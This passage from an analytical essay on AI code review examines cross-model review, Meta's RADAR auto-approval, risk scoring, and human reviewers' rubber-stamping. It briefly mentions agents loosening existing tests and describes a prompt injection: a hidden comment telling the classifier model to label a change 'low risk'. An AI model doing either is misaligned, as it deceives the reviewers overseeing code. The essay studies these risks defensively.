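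The measured benefit of reviewing in a new session is small. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier paper by Song, found that a review in a new session did better than a repeated review in the old one. Song later excluded a run of uncertain origin and compared the new session with a single review in the old one. The new session's F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of findings that were correct, was 28.6%, and the old session's was 27.1%. That difference could easily be due to chance. But starting a new session takes almost no effort, so a company doesn't need strong evidence to make it the default.

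### A different model, or just a better one

Using a different model to review is a more expensive remedy, and many engineers recommend it. Song tested the idea on 30 pieces of AI-written work containing 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the work, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Both pairs had two reviews, so the gain didn't come from reviewing more times.

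However, it may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material. The mixed pair did not find significantly more problems than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than the original model did when reviewing its own work. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code, and the others were tutorials and presentation scripts.

Which model writes the code and which reviews it can matter as much as using two different models. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and submitted either the original or a corrected version. Hidden tests graded the submissions.

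| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it broke 13 correct solutions and fixed three incorrect ones. Claude improved GPT-5.5's work a great deal, but the result was still slightly worse than Claude's own unreviewed solutions, which cost about half as much. For these problems, the stronger model was more useful for writing the code than for reviewing it. GPT-5.5 also fixed 21 of its own failures, which again suggests that a model can catch some of its own mistakes. Most commercial reviewers post comments instead of changing the code, so the author can reject a bad correction before it does harm.

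The evidence for using a second model is stronger in records from everyday work. Over five weeks, paddo ran 51 reviews in which other companies' models checked work that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of those reviews, the models found at least one serious bug, such as a refund counted twice or a flaw that let one user read another's files. But the 51 reviews included repeated rounds on the same work, and the 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes. Some code also changed between the two reviews, so some of the bugs weren't there when Claude reviewed it. Nobody ran Claude a second time for comparison, and an extra review by any model might have found some of the bugs.

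Four commercial reviewers overlapped even less. *Agentic Code Review* reports that when an engineer ran them on 146 pull requests, 93.4% of the 617 places they flagged were flagged by only one reviewer. Osmani takes this as a reason to use two reviewers that work differently, but tools that raised random false alarms would also rarely agree. The figure would be much more useful if it covered only findings that an engineer had confirmed.

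A second model may also help less as models improve. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors. There is a good case for using a second model on payment, login and permission code, where catching one more fault can easily justify the cost. For routine changes, a company should first check whether the second model catches faults that another run of the first would miss.

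### What a person and an AI reviewer catch together

Overlap also matters when a person and an AI reviewer check the same code. Suppose a batch of changes contains 12 faults, and that a person reviewing alone catches half of them and an AI reviewer a third. If their misses are independent, the AI reviewer catches two of the six faults that the person misses, so together they catch eight, or two thirds.

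| Situation | Found by the person | Added by the AI reviewer | Total of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person works alone | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Misses are independent | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| The AI reviewer finds only faults the person also finds | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The person relaxes and catches a quarter | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The person stops reading | 0 | 4 | 4 |

People tend to search less carefully when a machine has already checked something, an effect called automation bias. If the person trusts the AI reviewer and catches only a quarter of the faults, the pair catches half, no better than the person did alone. The AI reviewer's catch rate is still a third, so a company that measured only that rate would not notice that the person was catching fewer faults.

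The break-even point depends on how good the AI reviewer is. Say the person alone catches a share *p* of the faults, the AI reviewer catches a share *a*, and their misses are independent. The pair then catches more than the person would alone as long as the person, when working with the AI reviewer, still catches more than 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*). With the figures above, that is a quarter. If the AI reviewer caught half of the faults, the break-even point would be zero, and the person could stop reading without reducing the number caught. The faults that got through might still be different, perhaps more often involving unwritten business rules.

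Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code at Anthropic, said that for most changes the human reviewer skims for design problems and assumes that the AI review has covered whether the code works, according to O'Reilly. Her team therefore chose a version of the AI review that runs five to ten agents at once and has a very high catch rate. Wu said Anthropic still expected engineers to understand every line that an agent wrote for them, so part of the reading had moved from the reviewer to the author. That keeps a person involved, but the author asked for the change and may share the agent's misunderstanding of it.

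A company can measure the combined effect of human and AI review by planting faults in a sample of changes and showing the AI reviewer's comments on a random half of them. Human reviewers would review all the changes as usual, and engineers would remove the planted faults before merging. If people catch as many faults without the comments as with them, the company is paying for AI review that doesn't increase the number of faults caught.

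## Deciding which changes a person must review

When agents submit more changes than engineers can read, a company has to let some merge without human review. The company that He et al. studied began doing this late in the period their data cover. The risk depends on which changes skip review. At the online shop, a spelling correction on the returns page can go live unread, but a mistake in the code that issues refunds could cost thousands of euros before anyone notices.

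The simplest way to decide which changes a person must review is to keep a fixed list of harmless edits that can skip review. *Auto approvals* (2021) describes such a list at WordPress VIP, a company that hosts large websites. A bot there approves a change if every edit in it is of a listed type, such as altering only the white space in a PHP file. This kind of rule is easy to check, but few useful changes qualify, so most would still wait for a person.

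### Predicting which changes will cause incidents

Meta developed a broader method because of code freezes, periods such as the winter holidays when a company blocks most changes to avoid breakages while few engineers are at work. To let some changes through, Meta asked experts to list the files that were too important to change. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, checked this approach against past records. The experts' list would have held back 27.3% of all changes and caught 38% of the incidents. This is moderately better than holding back the same number at random, which would have caught about 27.3%. A statistical model that held back equally many changes would have caught 60.8%.

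A risk model can score a change by its content as well as by the file it edits. Adding a comment to a critical file is harmless, but a rule based only on a list of critical files would flag it like any other edit to that file. Meta built its current model, the Diff Risk Score, by fine-tuning a language model on past changes labelled by whether they had caused an incident. Meta (2025) counted 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing tests and reviewers.

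In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested an early version on 181,052 changes from 2023, which had led to 305 incidents. They ranked the changes by score and counted the incidents in the riskiest group.

| Riskiest share of changes | Share of incidents in that group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 88.5% |

The score is useful for ranking changes by risk, but it can't identify the faulty ones. The riskiest 10%, more than 18,000 changes, contained about 129 incidents, so over 99% of those changes were harmless. The safest half still contained about 35 incidents.

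The number of lines in a change is not a reliable measure of its risk. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, says his company, the backup service Rewind, doesn't use it as one. A 12-line change that adds an index to a table of 50 million rows can lock the table and take the service down, while 3,000 lines regenerated by a tool may carry almost no risk. Kurup (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, found that code complexity predicted risk at Amazon Prime Video considerably better than the number of lines added or deleted. Size still limits what a reviewer can handle, so Rewind's AI reviewer declines changes of more than about 10,000 lines.

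### Meta's RADAR, step by step

Meta now uses its risk score to decide which changes can merge without a human reviewer. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that over one year, lines per change merged by a person rose by 105.9% and changes per developer rose by 51%, which together suggest that lines per developer roughly tripled. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth to agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

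Meta's response was RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which runs each change through a series of checks and sends it to a person if any check fails. The checks depend on where the change came from.

| Source of the change | Risk limit | AI review of each change | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program applying a fixed rule | none | no | people approve the rule in advance |
| Program using AI to rewrite code | P20 | yes | people approve the setup in advance |
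| Agent following a runbook | P20, or P50 if on an approved list | yes | 60-day record, daily cap |
| Person | P5 | yes | role, experience, on-call team |

Meta checks a fixed rule once, such as one that renames a function everywhere it appears, because every resulting edit follows the same pattern. Meta's coding agent, RACER, follows runbooks, which are standing instructions for jobs such as removing unused code. The agent's output varies, so RADAR checks each change.

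Sorting changes by source works only if the records show who wrote each one. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, describes agents that acted through people's accounts, so their changes could appear to come from those people. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between human-written and AI-generated changes is also blurred at Meta. Mistaking an agent's change for a person's would at least subject it to a stricter risk limit.

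Next, the runbook must be eligible, which means that over the previous 60 days it caused no incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and merged a minimum number of changes. The minimum matters because a short clean record is weak evidence. A runbook that causes an incident once in 1,000 changes has an 82% chance of getting through 200 changes without one. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean changes.

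Each runbook also has a daily cap to limit the damage if it goes wrong. The cap ranges from 10 changes to 2,000 for runbooks with a good record. A denylist permanently blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas. A human author's eligibility depends on their job or recent experience and on whether their team has an on-call engineer.

RADAR then sends a change to a human reviewer, however safe it looks, if it modifies open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) or code that already needs extra reviews. It also checks human-written changes against lists of forbidden phrases and files.

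The risk score comes after these exclusions. P5 means that only the 5% of changes with the lowest scores qualify, P20 the lowest 20%, and P50 the lowest half. These limits are ranks, not probabilities of an incident, so if every change became twice as risky and the company recalculated the ranking, half would still pass at P50. Groups within Meta can set their own limits, and one group's limit for bots' changes is so loose that those changes effectively skip this step and rely on the AI reviewer.

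The AI reviewer reads the code and classifies each edit. Formatting, added logging and the removal of unused code count as safe, while bugs, security flaws and large structural changes count as risky. To approve a change, the reviewer must put every edit in a safe category and rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. To learn how reliable a rating of 8 is, a company would have to check how many changes with that rating turned out to be faulty, because the rating isn't an 80% chance of being right. Adams and colleagues don't report how many did.

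Automatic checks, including continuous integration, must also give acceptable results. An approved bot change then waits for a set time before merging. A person can still reject it during the wait, but the delay helps only if someone looks at the change. If a human's change passes, its author can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. A change that passes a stricter set of checks can skip the later review too.

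### RADAR's results

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, merged 331,720 of them, and reached 25,000 reviews a day. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from submitting a change to closing it. This can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, takes it to mean 3.3 times as fast, a cut of about 70%. If it instead means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the cut would be about 77%. The median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower.

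The results combine all the sources in the table above. RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, so most of the 25,000 reviews on a busy day were probably of changes from other sources. If many of those changes were mechanical edits made under fixed rules, the low incident rate is weaker evidence about agents' code than it seems.

The paper's rates also count every change that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. Some of those may never have merged at all, and an unmerged change can't cause an incident. If none of them merged, the incident rate among merged changes would be about 1.6 times as high, but still only about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, instead of 1/50.

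### How much sorting alone can explain

RADAR picks changes that look unlikely to cause incidents, so their incident rate should be low whether or not human review would have helped. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes, 20 of which cause incidents. Its risk score flags 10% of all changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents, the proportions Adams and colleagues use to illustrate Meta's score. Suppose also that people review the flagged changes and their review makes no difference.

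| Group | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and sent to a person | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Merged automatically | 9,000 | 8 | 0.089% |

The changes that people reviewed have 13.5 times the incident rate of those that merged automatically, entirely because of how the changes were sorted into the two groups. If a reviewer would have caught four of the eight faults in the automatic group, then skipping review caused four incidents, but the company would still report the same 13.5-fold difference.

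Meta's real data show a similar effect. In the 2023 test, the riskiest half of changes had 88.5% of the incidents and the safest half had 11.5%, a 7.7-fold difference in rate. For the difference to reach 50-fold, RADAR's other filters would have to lower the rate by another factor of 6.5. That is plausible, because they exclude regulated code and runbooks with a recent incident, and favor edits that don't affect how the product behaves. Outsiders can't check this without data on individual changes, which Meta doesn't release.

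Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. They offer more direct evidence in a footnote, where they report that experts examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer would have detected none of them. This is harder to dismiss than the ratios. People who know what went wrong tend to overestimate how easy it was to spot, which should have made the experts more likely to blame the lack of review. But Adams and colleagues report neither the number of incidents nor the experts' method. The experts' judgment also doesn't cover faults that engineers reverted or quietly repaired before they became incidents.

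The evidence for loosening the limits is weaker. Meta relaxed one risk limit from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety didn't suffer. They support this with the same two ratios they give for RADAR as a whole, one third and one fiftieth, and don't separate the periods before and after the limit was relaxed. A company that relaxes a limit should track the newly admitted changes separately, because combining them with the safer changes it already admitted could hide a problem.

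Comparisons between AI-written and human-written code have the same weakness. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the software company Intercom, reports a revert rate of 0.53% for AI-written backend code and 5.39% for code written by people. If engineers gave agents the routine work and kept the difficult changes, the agents' code would look safer even if the agents were worse at every task. The figures also provide little evidence about automatic approval. Agents drove more than 93% of Intercom's changes and only about 19% merged without a human reviewer, so people were still approving most of the agents' work.

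### Comparing changes of equal risk

Randomly assigning eligible changes to human review would show whether the review makes a difference. Meta could take changes that had passed every check, send a random half to a person anyway, and compare the outcomes. The two halves would be alike in risk, so any difference beyond chance would come from the review.

Meta has already run a trial like this on its riskiest changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly divided 15,794 changes between ordinary review and review with an additional recommended reviewer and a warning before merging. The second group received about 6% more comments, and 9.56% more of its changes ended with a score below the high-risk limit. Processing time rose by less than half a percent. However, the trial didn't measure incidents, and a lower score is only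 a prediction by the model that flagged the change.

A trial that counted incidents would have to be very large. If other changes cause incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17%, RADAR's rate, at one fiftieth of that, would be about one incident in 30,000 changes. Its 331,720 merged changes would then have caused about 11 incidents. Splitting those changes randomly into two halves would leave five or six incidents in each, too few to detect even a halving of the incident rate. Counting reverts would give an answer sooner because they are more common. Reviewers could also record every serious fault they found in the sampled changes before the merge.

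The closest published comparison is *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026), which describes a codebase at Vercel, a web hosting company. The codebase receives more than 400 changes a week and includes the company's sign-up pages and documentation. A language model quotes evidence from each change and labels the change high or low risk. Low-risk changes can merge without human review, but engineers can still ask for it.

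Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. The combined revert rate was about 0.17%, a tenth of the codebase's earlier rate of 1.7%. The reviewed changes did almost as well as the unreviewed ones, so comparing only the unreviewed changes with the earlier rate could give the new process too much credit.

Some selection bias remains, because engineers decided which changes to have reviewed and may have chosen the ones they were unsure about. There were also only two reverts, both among reviewed changes. If review made no difference, this would happen by chance about 19% of the time. Phamous and colleagues calculate that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%, above the 0.39% they found for reviewed ones. This is good evidence that skipping review doesn't cause a large increase in reverts, but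 a small increase is still possible.

Vercel also has some evidence that reviewers spent the time saved on riskier changes. The wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 to 9.0 hours, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. These are comparisons over time, and the risk labels may have prompted reviewers to look for security problems.

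### What always goes to a person

The rules that Adams and colleagues, Phamous and colleagues and North describe reserve different code for people.

| | Meta | Vercel | Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always needs a person | open-source and financial-reporting code, listed files | login, payments, data integrity, security, infrastructure | login, permissions, secrets, encryption, approval rules |
| Size limit | no fixed limit given | under 100 files | about 10,000 lines |
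| Share approved automatically | 60% of eligible changes | 58% of all changes | about 40% of all changes |
| Trial before use | gradual rollout | silent labels, then visible ones | one week of verdicts with no effect |

A company should begin with the mistakes it could not easily undo, such as deleting customers' data, exposing a secret or charging the wrong amount. It should then find the code where those mistakes could happen and require a person to review every change there. Anthropic goes further by requiring strict human approval for some entire codebases, according to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*.

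Ordinary code that checks file names should enforce the list of files that need a person's review, because a model will miss some cases. Vercel's model labels 92% of security changes as high risk, so about one in 12 would skip review if the label alone decided. Vercel therefore also requires a person to review changes to certain files, whatever the label. Rewind had an AI scan each of its codebases and suggest files to protect, and people then checked the suggestions one codebase at a time. Rewind's list includes the file that contains the approval rules.

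The shop's delivery repair is a good test of such a list. It changes only one character and could easily look like a minor correction, but it affects what customers pay. The shop should therefore protect its pricing rules as well as its payment code.

### What may skip review

The best candidates for automatic approval are changes that affect little and are quick to undo, such as correcting documentation, adjusting colors and removing unused code. Rewind also approves many one-line changes that move a program to a new version of an internal library, because the library's tests have already covered the new code. North expects the share of automatic approvals to fall as the system covers more original work. A high share of automatic approvals therefore may not save reviewers much time.

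Companies disagree about whether a person must review changes to tests. Vercel treats these changes as low risk, while Meta bars runbooks with "test" in their names from merging automatically. Caution makes sense for edits to existing tests because agents sometimes loosen them. New tests are safer, and Meta's AI reviewer counts adding them as a sign that a change is safe.

Who wrote a change also matters, because someone could write one to deceive the model that classifies it. They might add a code comment that tells the model to choose "low risk", perhaps in characters that people can't see. Vercel removes such characters and never automatically approves a change from a first-time contributor. Rewind lets its AI reviewer approve an agent's change but requires a person to merge it.

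### Starting small and widening the limits

A company should first run the system without letting it exempt any change from review. Vercel's team hid the model's labels from engineers for about three weeks while it corrected the model's instructions. Engineers could then see and dispute the labels before low-risk changes began to skip review. A company can also stop at the second stage, showing people the labels but still reviewing every change. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes a Google team that attaches an AI-written risk assessment to every change to help human reviewers decide where to look.

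Rewind required its AI reviewer to agree with people 90% of the time before it could approve anything. Since then, the AI and people have agreed on about 99% of the approved changes that people also reviewed. But high agreement is easy to reach on low-risk changes. At Vercel, people requested corrections on only 0.9% of them, so a program that approved every one unread would almost always agree with the reviewers. Testing an AI reviewer with deliberately planted faults is more informative. Anthropic's security team does this by trying to get malicious changes past its new AI reviewers, according to Clinton.

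Once the system is in use, the company should widen one limit at a time and keep having people review some of the changes that are eligible for automated approval. Anthropic has people check a sample of automated approvals that is weighted toward risky ones. Weighting the sample this way probably finds more faults per hour of reading, while a purely random sample makes it simpler to estimate how many faults automated approval misses. Either would preserve some of the learning that review used to provide. Adams and colleagues warn that more of this learning could be lost as automation expands, though they consider the trade-off favorable so far.

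Replacing the AI reviewer's model can affect which changes pass, even if the written rules stay the same. Stark describes a policy at Ona, which makes tools for software developers, that treats a new model as a material change. The head of product design and engineering must approve any edit to the criteria or the reviewer's instructions. A company could also run a new model silently until it passes the same tests as the old one.

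### When to withdraw permission

A company should decide in advance what would make it stop letting changes skip review. Vercel planned to end its experiment if the revert rate or the number of rollbacks (returns to an earlier released version) reached about three times the normal level, or if engineers turned against it. The revert limit came to 5.1%. Low-risk changes had a revert rate of about 0.17%, so this limit was far too loose for them and would have allowed a 30-fold increase. Phamous and colleagues also mention a stricter 1% limit, which suits those changes better. A company should base the limit on the past revert rate of the changes that skip review.

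A company can require human review again for one source of changes without requiring it for the rest. Under Meta's 60-day rule, a single incident returns a runbook's changes to human review, and the denylist can make that permanent. This requires tracing each incident to the change that caused it. Rewind's system links incident reports to the AI reviewer's original verdicts, and the company formally reviews the results every quarter. When its engineers tell the reviewer to ignore a kind of warning, that instruction expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again.

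A company can also sort its changes correctly and still have an incident. During Vercel's experiment, the model labeled a change to the site's redirects as high risk and sent it to a person, who approved it. The change caused the experiment's only rollback that involved an incident.

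## Keeping human approval from becoming a formality

The person who approved Vercel's redirect change may have been careful, since careful people miss faults too. But sending risky changes to people helps only if they examine them, and people who approve a long series of mostly harmless things tend to stop looking closely. When someone approves a change without examining it enough to have found a serious fault, the approval is a rubber stamp, but it looks the same in the company's records as a careful one.

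### Why people stop looking

Psychologists have long studied this problem. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people looking for an object in cluttered pictures missed it far more often when few of the pictures contained one.

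Serious faults in code are rare too. In Meta's 2023 data, about one change in 594 led to an incident. At that rate, an engineer who approves 20 changes a week would approve one that causes an incident about every seven months. If skimming doubled the rate, the first incident would still take more than three months to appear, on average, and until then skimming would look efficient.

Automation bias also makes reviewers relax, because they may assume that the tests and the AI reviewer have already caught any obvious fault. Oversight can get worse with time, too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people lose skills they no longer practise.

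Eric Brandwine, a vice president and engineer at Amazon Security, argues that human approval becomes less reliable with repetition. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes his interview with The Register, in which he compares approving agents' actions to answering alarms in an emergency room. New staff respond to every beep, but after enough false alarms they become less disciplined and eventually ignore a real one. He expects reviewers of agents' actions to start well and "pretty quickly" do a poor job. The comparison is plausible, but he gives no measurements, and Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, which customers can use more heavily if nobody has to approve each step.

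Engineers' accounts add some causes specific to agent-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used language models to sort the claims in a sample of articles and Reddit threads, then built a theory by hand of how agents affect review. In these accounts, the volume of code makes people skim, and long stretches of reviewing make them less willing to do it well. Agents' code also tends to look clean and conventional, which makes reviewers less careful. Reviewers can't ask the author why the code is the way it is, so they have to reconstruct its purpose before judging whether it works. Some engineers react the other way and read every line with suspicion. The paper presents all this as a set of hypotheses, and people who post about code review may not be typical of those who do it.

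Deadlines also push reviewers to approve changes quickly. Colleagues notice a delayed review within hours, while a fault may take months to appear. At a company with a target for merged changes, like the one He and colleagues studied, a slow reviewer also lowers a figure that managers track.

### Experiments on approval

The largest direct test of human approval involves commands rather than code changes. Claude Code used to ask users by default before running a command or editing a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue". Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

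Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had been changed, so approving the request did no harm. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

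Repetition seems to have made people less likely to reject the dangerous command, but about five in six approved it even early on. Some of the decline may also reflect a change in who was still participating, because people who click through requests quickly reach the fiftieth request sooner.

Code reviewers probably do better than these testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A permission request also interrupts other work, whereas reviewers have set aside time to review. Anthropic published the result while announcing an automatic replacement for these requests, which blocked 89% of the same commands and missed only six that the testers caught. The 13.6% is good evidence that requiring a click doesn't make people examine what they are approving, but it isn't an estimate of how many faults code reviewers find.

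Experiments with code are smaller, and their results are mixed. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject proposed revisions, and varied both the complexity of the code and whether a label named a person or an AI as the author. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but the label had no statistically detectable effect. Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine, but the changes came from a repair tool that predated large language models.

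Tang and colleagues had 28 participants check and repair AI-written code. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), people were unreliable at recognizing such code without help, and telling them where it came from led to more checking of some kinds and better repairs. A company should label agent-written changes, if only because reviewers can't reliably identify them unaided and investigators may need to later. But Singh's larger experiment found no effect, so the company shouldn't count on labels to make reviewers find more faults.

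The engineer who asked for the code may also be too confident in it. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. A reviewer learns little when an overconfident engineer says the change is fine.

### What reviewers report and what they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with agents than with people. In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues reported a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. Each person answered matching questions about changes written by people and by AI.

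| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Has high or very high trust in the code at first | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks the change if part of it can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves it anyway and records the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

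*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, asked the same people about the burden of review. Some 78% said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. If tests passed, 52.3% would probably accept a person's refactoring (a rewrite meant to leave behavior unchanged) without asking for more explanation, compared with 19.7% for an AI's refactoring. The survey may exaggerate this gap because the question about AI came second and specifically mentioned human explanation.

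Many respondents resented doing work that the submitter had skipped. One described a change that saved its author ten minutes but took an hour to review. Of the 128 people who gave usable answers about unequal effort, 57% linked the effort they put into a review to the effort they could see from the contributor. This suggests that approval can also become a formality when the author hasn't read the agent's code, because the reviewer may then feel less obliged to read it.

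Records of reviewers' behavior are less reassuring than their answers. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Rahman's team recruited some of its respondents from the same collection of projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their latest ones.

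The reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, since approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% of reviews in January to 29.1% in June. But all the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, so the extra approvals may have been deserved. They argue that growing trust alone would not have changed the amount of commenting, and they interpret the drop in comments as a sign of less inspection. That argument is weak, because a careful reviewer would also comment less if the code had improved.

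Agarwal and colleagues found what appears to be the opposite trend. The share of merged agent-written changes on GitHub with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the share for human-written changes. Both trends could be real if more changes were reviewed but each review was lighter. In 40.1% of the agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agent-written changes look better reviewed than human-written ones; otherwise, they look worse reviewed.

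### Why comments and silence are hard to read

Agent-written changes often draw more discussion than human-written ones, which is a reasonable objection to the idea that people approve them without scrutiny. Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code, according to Rahman's paper on review cost. In the Jellyfish data, comments per change also rose after firms adopted agents. Extra rounds can mean close scrutiny or that an agent needed several attempts to fix something simple.

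Human reviewers have left fewer comments per line of code in at least one large sample. Bodkin and colleagues studied merged changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. By June 2026, changes with signs of AI use received 36% as many human comments per thousand lines as changes in early 2024. Changes without such signs received 46% as many, though some of these may also have involved AI, since many tools leave no trace. Agents may also write longer code that needs less discussion per line, so the decline is a warning sign but doesn't measure how much of the code people read.

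A silent approval is even harder to interpret, because it may follow careful work. Respondents to the trust survey said they gave running the code higher priority when reviewing AI-written changes, and doing so usually leaves no record on the code host. We therefore can't tell from the fall in substantive review at He and colleagues' company how many of its silent approvals were rubber stamps.

Approval times can partly show whether reviewers read the changes they approve. Nobody can read a 1,000-line change in 20 seconds, so a company can count the approvals that came too quickly for any reading to get a minimum number of rubber stamps. A long interval is much weaker evidence of reading, because the reviewer may have left the change open while doing something else. To learn how well reviewers examine changes, the company has to test the reviewers.

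### Making each approval easier to do well

The most common recommendation is to keep changes small. About half the respondents in the review-cost survey said they postpone or skip reviewing very large AI-written changes that nobody has broken into parts. Singh's experiment provides some indirect support, since people accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

An old rule of thumb, from a study at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells review software, is to read 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than about 500 lines an hour. At that pace, reading the average developer's monthly output at the company with the doubling target would take 25 hours, up from about ten and a half before the target. Some of those lines are in generated files that nobody needs to read, but 25 hours is most of a working week. Unless managers set that time aside, reviewers will probably read faster.

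Splitting a 1,000-line change into ten changes of 100 lines also means ten approvals instead of one, and repetition is part of what makes approval a formality. Reviewers who each see only one part may also miss a fault in how two parts work together. A company should split changes where each part makes sense alone, and reduce the number of approvals by letting low-risk changes skip human review.

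A reviewer can also approve a written plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This shows that people often disagree when they get a decision of a sensible size, but it doesn't prove that they examine plans more carefully. A plan is more likely than a command to contain something the user didn't want, and sending one back may be an ordinary part of refining it. At the online shop, a plan saying that delivery is free on orders of "more than €50" would expose the misunderstanding in one sentence, before the agent wrote any code.

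The plan also helps whoever reviews the code later, since it records what the change was for. But it can't show that the agent followed it. An agent could write the correct rule in the plan and the wrong comparison in the code, and a reviewer who had already approved the plan might be less inclined to check the code.

Reviewers need evidence of what the code does. A third of the people who proposed team rules in the review-cost survey wanted evidence suited to the type of change. A database change might come with results from a trial run and instructions for undoing the change, and a page change might come with screenshots. For a bug fix, a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new is useful evidence. Some respondents distrusted explanations written by a language model, so where possible the company's own test system should generate the evidence, rather than the agent describing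 what it did. None of these studies measured whether reviewers who receive such evidence find more faults.

Fewer, longer reviews make sense for similar reasons. An engineer might set aside an hour for three important changes instead of approving 15 between other tasks. Anthropic's experiment gives some support for limiting consecutive decisions, but it didn't test longer reviews. Requiring senior engineers to approve more changes could make things worse, because they already review a great deal.

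Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, showing them how their approval rates have changed, and having someone check long runs of approvals. These ideas are untested. Rotation sends more changes to people who don't know the code, and at the Jellyfish firms people familiar with the code did most of the reviewing. Long runs of approvals also happen by chance, since a careful reviewer who finds fault with one change in ten has about a 12% chance of approving any given 20 in a row. A run like that is a good reason to reread a few of the changes, but it isn't enough to accuse the reviewer of carelessness.

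### Asking people to explain the code

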